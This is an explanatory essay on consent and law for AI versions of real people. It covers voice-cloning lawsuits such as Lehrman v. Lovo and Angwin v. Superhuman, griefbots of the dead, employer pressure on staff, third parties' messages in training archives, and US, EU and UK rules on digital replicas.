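Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two American voice actors, made recordings for strangers who hired them through the website Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that the strangers worked for Lovo, an AI voice company, and had told the actors that the recordings were only for internal and academic research. The actors say that Lovo used the recordings to create and sell clones of their voices. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), a federal judge in New York let their claims for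 breach of contract and misuse of their likeness go ahead, but dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true.

The actors had consented, but not to this use. To be useful, consent should therefore name a purpose, and the system should enforce it. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) proposes checking every request against the purpose, channel, duration and form of use that the person permitted, and blocking anything else. If Anna licensed an AI version of herself for her statistics course, the system would block a request for it to record an advertisement for the university. The paper includes a pilot test of such checks but presents the whole framework as a design hypothesis, not a validated standard.

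Consent can include quite detailed limits on what an AI version is used for. *Cognitive Digital Twins* describes a hypothetical employee, Maya, who lets her AI version draft messages but not send them, and attend meetings but not commit her to deadlines. She also lets it read her work documents but not her private messages.

Consenting to new statements by an AI version is harder than licensing a recording, because the person can't know beforehand what the AI will say. Danaher and Nyholm would let the person try the AI version before its release and veto it, but a few hours of testing can only sample what it will say to thousands of strangers. Caryn Marjorie expected her AI version to treat fans much as she would.

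The person can still limit the risk by insisting on approving each draft, keeping the AI version to subjects on which she has a settled view, or restricting who may talk to it. Young distinguishes control over how a simulation presents someone from control over the relationships it makes possible. For example, Anna might be content with an accurate AI version of herself but still not want her students to practise asking her out.

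Consent can also become outdated. A woman who agrees to be copied at 25 may have an AI version that still expresses her old political views when she is 50. Danaher and Nyholm would require new consent whenever someone plans to change the AI version or its use, but that rule doesn't cover this case, because only the woman has changed. An expiry date on her consent would solve this, because the operator would have to ask her again.

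She may want to stop sooner. *Cognitive Digital Twins* describes a right to pause, narrow, export or deactivate an AI version, subject to constraints such as medical records and other people's rights. How much a withdrawal achieves depends on how the builder made the system. An operator can block new requests at once and delete the archive used for retrieval. If the builder fine-tuned a model on her messages, deleting them leaves their influence in the model, so the operator must discard the model too. None of these steps affects copies people have already downloaded or another company's version, such as the one of Marjorie that Forever Voices kept running.

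### When an employer asks

Suppose a university invites its lecturers to license AI versions of themselves, and one of them, Anna, is on a one-year contract. Nobody threatens her, but she knows the university will soon decide whose contracts to renew, and that her colleagues have agreed. If she signs, her signature is weak evidence that she wants an AI version.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if people give it freely, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually do so when their employer is asking. An employer can rely on other legal grounds, but then it shouldn't describe the arrangement as the employee's choice.

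Danaher and Nyholm also worry that employers could keep using an AI version of someone they have dismissed. They mention universities in Canada and Britain that went on showing recorded lectures by staff who had died. Unlike a recording, an AI version could also teach a new syllabus, saying things the lecturer never said.

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a contract term unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the term lets a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness replace work they would have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. This would help an actor whose contract vaguely grants rights in "all media", but not Anna if her contract clearly described an AI tutor that she felt unable to refuse, or if the tutor only wrote text. She would be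 better off if the AI version had to end when her job did, and if a union had agreed the terms for everyone so that refusing didn't single her out.

### Who decides for the dead?

Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* sorts AI versions by whether the person is living or dead and whether they consented. Most of the dead were never asked, so they neither consented nor refused.

On a strict view, a person who left no instructions has not consented to being copied. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) argues that an AI version of a dead person should rest on what that person intended while alive, and should use only data that people supplied for the purpose. The dead can't correct a misquotation or withdraw consent, so it seems reasonable to want their agreement beforehand. Daniel Dennett agreed to an AI version of himself before he died. But few people have made such arrangements, and the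 strict view would forbid most of the griefbots that mourners have built so far, including those that a widow kept private on her own laptop.

Letting relatives decide would avoid that result. They often know better than anyone what the person would have wanted, and they bear the loss. They may also be the only people with a reason to object to a stranger's version, as Qiao Renliang's father did when he demanded the removal of the video of his son. People already leave many decisions to their families, from funeral arrangements to whether to publish an unfinished novel.

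However, relatives have their own interests. They may want money, comfort, or an AI version of their father that is less stern than he was. Brothers and sisters can disagree, and perhaps none of them knows what he told his friends. When a son speaks about his father at a funeral, listeners know the words are the son's, but if he writes lines for an AI version of his father, they may credit the words to the father, as the judge did with the forgiveness voiced by Christopher Pelkey's AI version.

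Relatives' right to refuse an AI version of a dead person could be broader than their right to permit one. Refusing carries little risk of misrepresenting the person, because nobody then says anything in their name. A daughter might be allowed to make a griefbot for herself from letters her father wrote to her, but need evidence of his wishes before letting it advertise insurance or endorse a candidate.

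A mourner who subscribes to a griefbot also depends on the company that runs it. In *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, Zohny (2025) asks who controls the dead. A family may decide carefully what a dead relative's griefbot can say, but that decision offers little protection if the company can change the underlying model.

Some people are alive but can no longer consent. For AI versions that preserve how someone was before an illness, *Non-death loss and GenAI* recommends regular reassessment and consent from both the caregiver and the person represented, or that person's surrogate. If the person never consented and there is no valid surrogate arrangement, the paper recommends restricting the AI version's use. A man with dementia may also meet his own AI version, which could upset him even if he agreed to it ten years ago. It isn't obvious that his earlier consent should then take priority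 over his distress.

*What might Confucius say?* (Jecker, Nie and Ho, 2026) offers a Confucian perspective on AI versions of patients who are newly dead, dying or comatose. Where people regard a medical decision as partly the family's, considering only what the patient signed may seem too narrow.

### Other people's messages

Someone who agrees to be copied by an AI can't consent for everyone who has written to them. The AI version in the Personal Imitation Game drew on ten years of one man's messages. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that the archive involved 2,949 other people, including friends, colleagues and partners, who had not explicitly consented. While preparing the archive, the man reread messages close friends had sent him in confidence, and some of those friends had since died.

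*The Making of Digital Ghosts* would require permission from everyone implicated. With an archive of this size, that amounts to a ban. Even if 99% of the correspondents agreed, about 29 would refuse, and the builder would have to find and remove everything about them.

Using only the man's own messages doesn't solve the problem, because they can still reveal other people's secrets. If he once wrote "so sorry about the miscarriage" to a friend, that message discloses the friend's private information. Wellyanto and colleagues removed other people's names, which protects them somewhat but limits what the system can usefully recall. They used the messages for retrieval, did not train a model on them, and planned to destroy the archive when the study closed. A researcher was also ready to stop any chat in which the AI leaked someone's details, but no leaks occurred.

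They explain the objection with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Ben may have told Anna by text that he was thinking of leaving university. He probably expected her to remember it, and perhaps to mention it to her husband, but not to make it available to 300 students through a chatbot.

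A defender of such archives could argue that people have always reused what others wrote to them, and that hardly anyone could publish a memoir if every correspondent had a veto. This argument is much stronger for an AI version that only its owner uses than for one that talks to the public. A memoirist chooses which stories to tell, while a public AI version might repeat any of them to anyone who asks the right question.

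A product that millions of people could install has since drawn the same objection. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, draft replies and send them. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the user has to approve the access but that the other people in the conversations do not. The security expert Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware and said that his correspondents would never learn that he had given a third party access. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout found the comparison "a little too strong" because the plugin is off by default, but he still saw a significant risk.

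OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and doesn't upload or index the whole history. It also says that conversations with ChatGPT stay on the Mac by default, but if a user stores one in the cloud, any messages quoted in it are stored there too. A system that can search a person's old messages and draft her next one already has much of what a retrieval-based AI version of her needs, although the plugin by itself isn't an AI version of anyone.

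Wellyanto and colleagues think that messaging platforms should handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person, respect a refusal for one conversation and cut off access later. This would be hard to enforce, since the plugin reads a copy on the user's own computer. It is also impossible to get consent for a ten-year-old conversation from someone who has since changed her number.

### Laws that protect a face or a voice

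*Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) traces the term "digital replica" to technical work on copying physical objects, such as museum artefacts, as faithfully as possible. Lawmakers have since applied the term to people, and they mostly define a replica by how it looks or sounds. The table shows what this definition leaves out.

| Rule | Status | What it protects | Unnamed text in someone's style |
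|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Not covered |
| California's AB 2602 | In force since January 2025 | Workers who sign away their voice or likeness | Not covered |
| California's AB 1836 | In force since January 2025 | Voice and likeness of dead people with commercial value | Not covered |
| Washington's law on forged digital likenesses | In force since July 2025 | Victims of deceptive images and recordings | Not covered |
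| US NO FAKES bill | Reintroduced in April 2025 | Voice and visual likeness | Not covered |
| Danish copyright amendment | Proposed by the government in 2025 | Appearance, voice and similar features | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | People who see or talk to AI | Partly covered |
| GDPR | Applies since 2018 | Living people's personal data | Sometimes covered |
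| UK digital twin bill | Planned for September 2026 | Appearance, thinking and personality | Probably covered |

Tennessee's act covers simulated voices as well as real ones. According to the British MP Onwurah in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the act creates a property right that people can license and that passes to their heirs. That suits singers, but it also means a young singer can sell the right too cheaply.

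AB 1836 lets heirs sue when someone uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film or sound recording without permission. It protects only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value, so a bus driver's children probably could not use it to stop a stranger from making a griefbot of him.

A Washington law makes it a crime to pass off a forged recording or image of someone as genuine in order to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate. A clearly labelled clone would fall outside this law even if the person never agreed to be copied, although the state's older law on personality rights might still apply to commercial use.

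The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a right over realistic replicas of their voice and appearance, and a way to have unauthorised ones taken down. A living adult could license a replica for no more than ten years at a time. That limit would cover the woman whose AI version still argues her old politics, at least if it has her face or voice.

Onwurah says Denmark has granted its citizens full ownership of their face, voice and body. That is a broader right than the one in the proposal the Danish government published in 2025, which would let people object when someone shares a realistic digital imitation of them without consent.

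### A journalist's name on advice she never gave

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which offered paying users comments "inspired by" well-known writers. *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (Angwin, 2026) describes how it worked. A user who uploaded a draft would read that the software was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", an investigative journalist, and then see tips such as "Sharpen the opening" beside her name. Clicking a tip brought up a longer suggestion and an example to insert. The service cost $12 a month.

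Angwin had never agreed to this and found out from another journalist's article. In March 2026 she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in New York on behalf of hundreds of people. She argues that users could blame her for bad advice, and that the software may draw the wrong conclusions from her work. She called the product "a deepfake of my mind" in an article quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*.

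Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the tool also imitated dead academics, and that none of the people listed appears to have given permission. Superhuman switched the tool off. beSpacific's *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission* reproduces a statement in which the company apologised and promised experts "real control" over whether and how it represents them.

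Angwin objects to a copy of her mind, but her legal claims depend on her name and identity. New York's law forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for trade without written consent, and California has similar rules. In *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, Schneider also treats the case as a dispute over the commercial use of identity.

Suppose Grammarly had built the same system from her articles and labelled it "investigative journalist". It would give the same advice, perhaps in the same words, but she would probably lose her claim under the New York statute. California's common-law right covers a person's identity more broadly, so she might have a case there if readers could still recognise her. Copyright wouldn't help much, because it protects her sentences but not her style or her ideas about how to open a story. Likewise, the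 novelists whose books Chakrabarty and colleagues used for fine-tuning may be able to object to the copying of their books, but not to the imitation of their style as such.

That gap has a purpose, because writers learn by imitating other writers, and a law against borrowing someone's opinions would be absurd. But an AI version can imitate one particular person all day, for money, and there is no obvious legal way to distinguish this from influence.

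### Rules that protect the audience

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act protects the people who might be deceived. It applies from 2 August 2026, although an amending regulation, described in Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed other parts of the act. A company that provides a chatbot must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* adds that nobody has to label older deepfakes.

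The EU AI Act requires visible labels on only some AI-generated content. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that organisations must label deepfakes they make with AI, but that only images, audio and video count as deepfakes. Text needs a visible label only if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* notes that human review or editorial control removes that duty. The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* reports that the European Commission's final guidelines, from July 2026, extend the definition of deepfakes to digital replicas and distinctive personal characteristics. An imitation in sound or pictures might therefore count as a deepfake because it copies a person's mannerisms, but an email that copies their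 turns of phrase would not.

If a company offers a chatbot that imitates Anna, Article 50 requires it to tell Ben that he is talking to AI. It doesn't require the company to ask Anna's permission or tell Ben whether she agreed, so a labelled AI version can comply even if she hates it. The label may also help her less than it helps Ben, since in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments a warning removed only part of a fake video's effect on its victim.

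### Personal data, and a British bill

The GDPR covers information about any identifiable living person, so it can apply even to AI versions that only write text. If a company builds one from Anna's posts, she can ask what data the company holds, object to the use and, in many cases, demand deletion. She could also argue that an invented opinion under her name is inaccurate personal data.

The company doesn't always need her consent, because the GDPR allows other grounds for using her data, including legitimate interests that outweigh hers. The regulation doesn't protect the dead, although EU countries can pass their own rules for them. It also exempts purely personal or household activities. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this exemption leaves a private archive outside the regulation but doesn't give anyone permission to use the archive, and they doubt that the exemption covers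 research. A company that provides the tools for a private AI version still has to comply with the regulation.

Deletion is also harder when a model doesn't need a separate archive of someone's writing to imitate them. Claude Opus 5.5 could imitate some Reddit users from their usernames alone, so deleting a folder of Anna's posts might not stop a large model from sounding like her. Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick (2026) argue in *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas* that legal rules need matching technical design, such as keeping personal data private by default. That would help with future AI versions, but it wouldn't remove what existing models have already learned.

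Onwurah's bill would close the gap for text more directly by banning anyone from creating a digital twin of a person without that person's explicit consent. Children under 13 could not consent. Her outline mentions possible exemptions for educational research and for people who have died. She planned to introduce the bill in the House of Commons on 9 September 2026 under the ten-minute rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new bill. Few such bills become law without the government's support.

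Her provisional definition includes simulations of "cognitive performance", with characteristics such as knowledge, personality, values and preferences. It doesn't require a name, a face or a voice, so it could cover an unlabelled imitation of Angwin's editing. She also means it to cover the profiles that technology companies build from people's purchases and viewing habits to predict their behaviour. It might also cover a student's chatbot that parodies a newspaper columnist, unless Parliament exempted that too.
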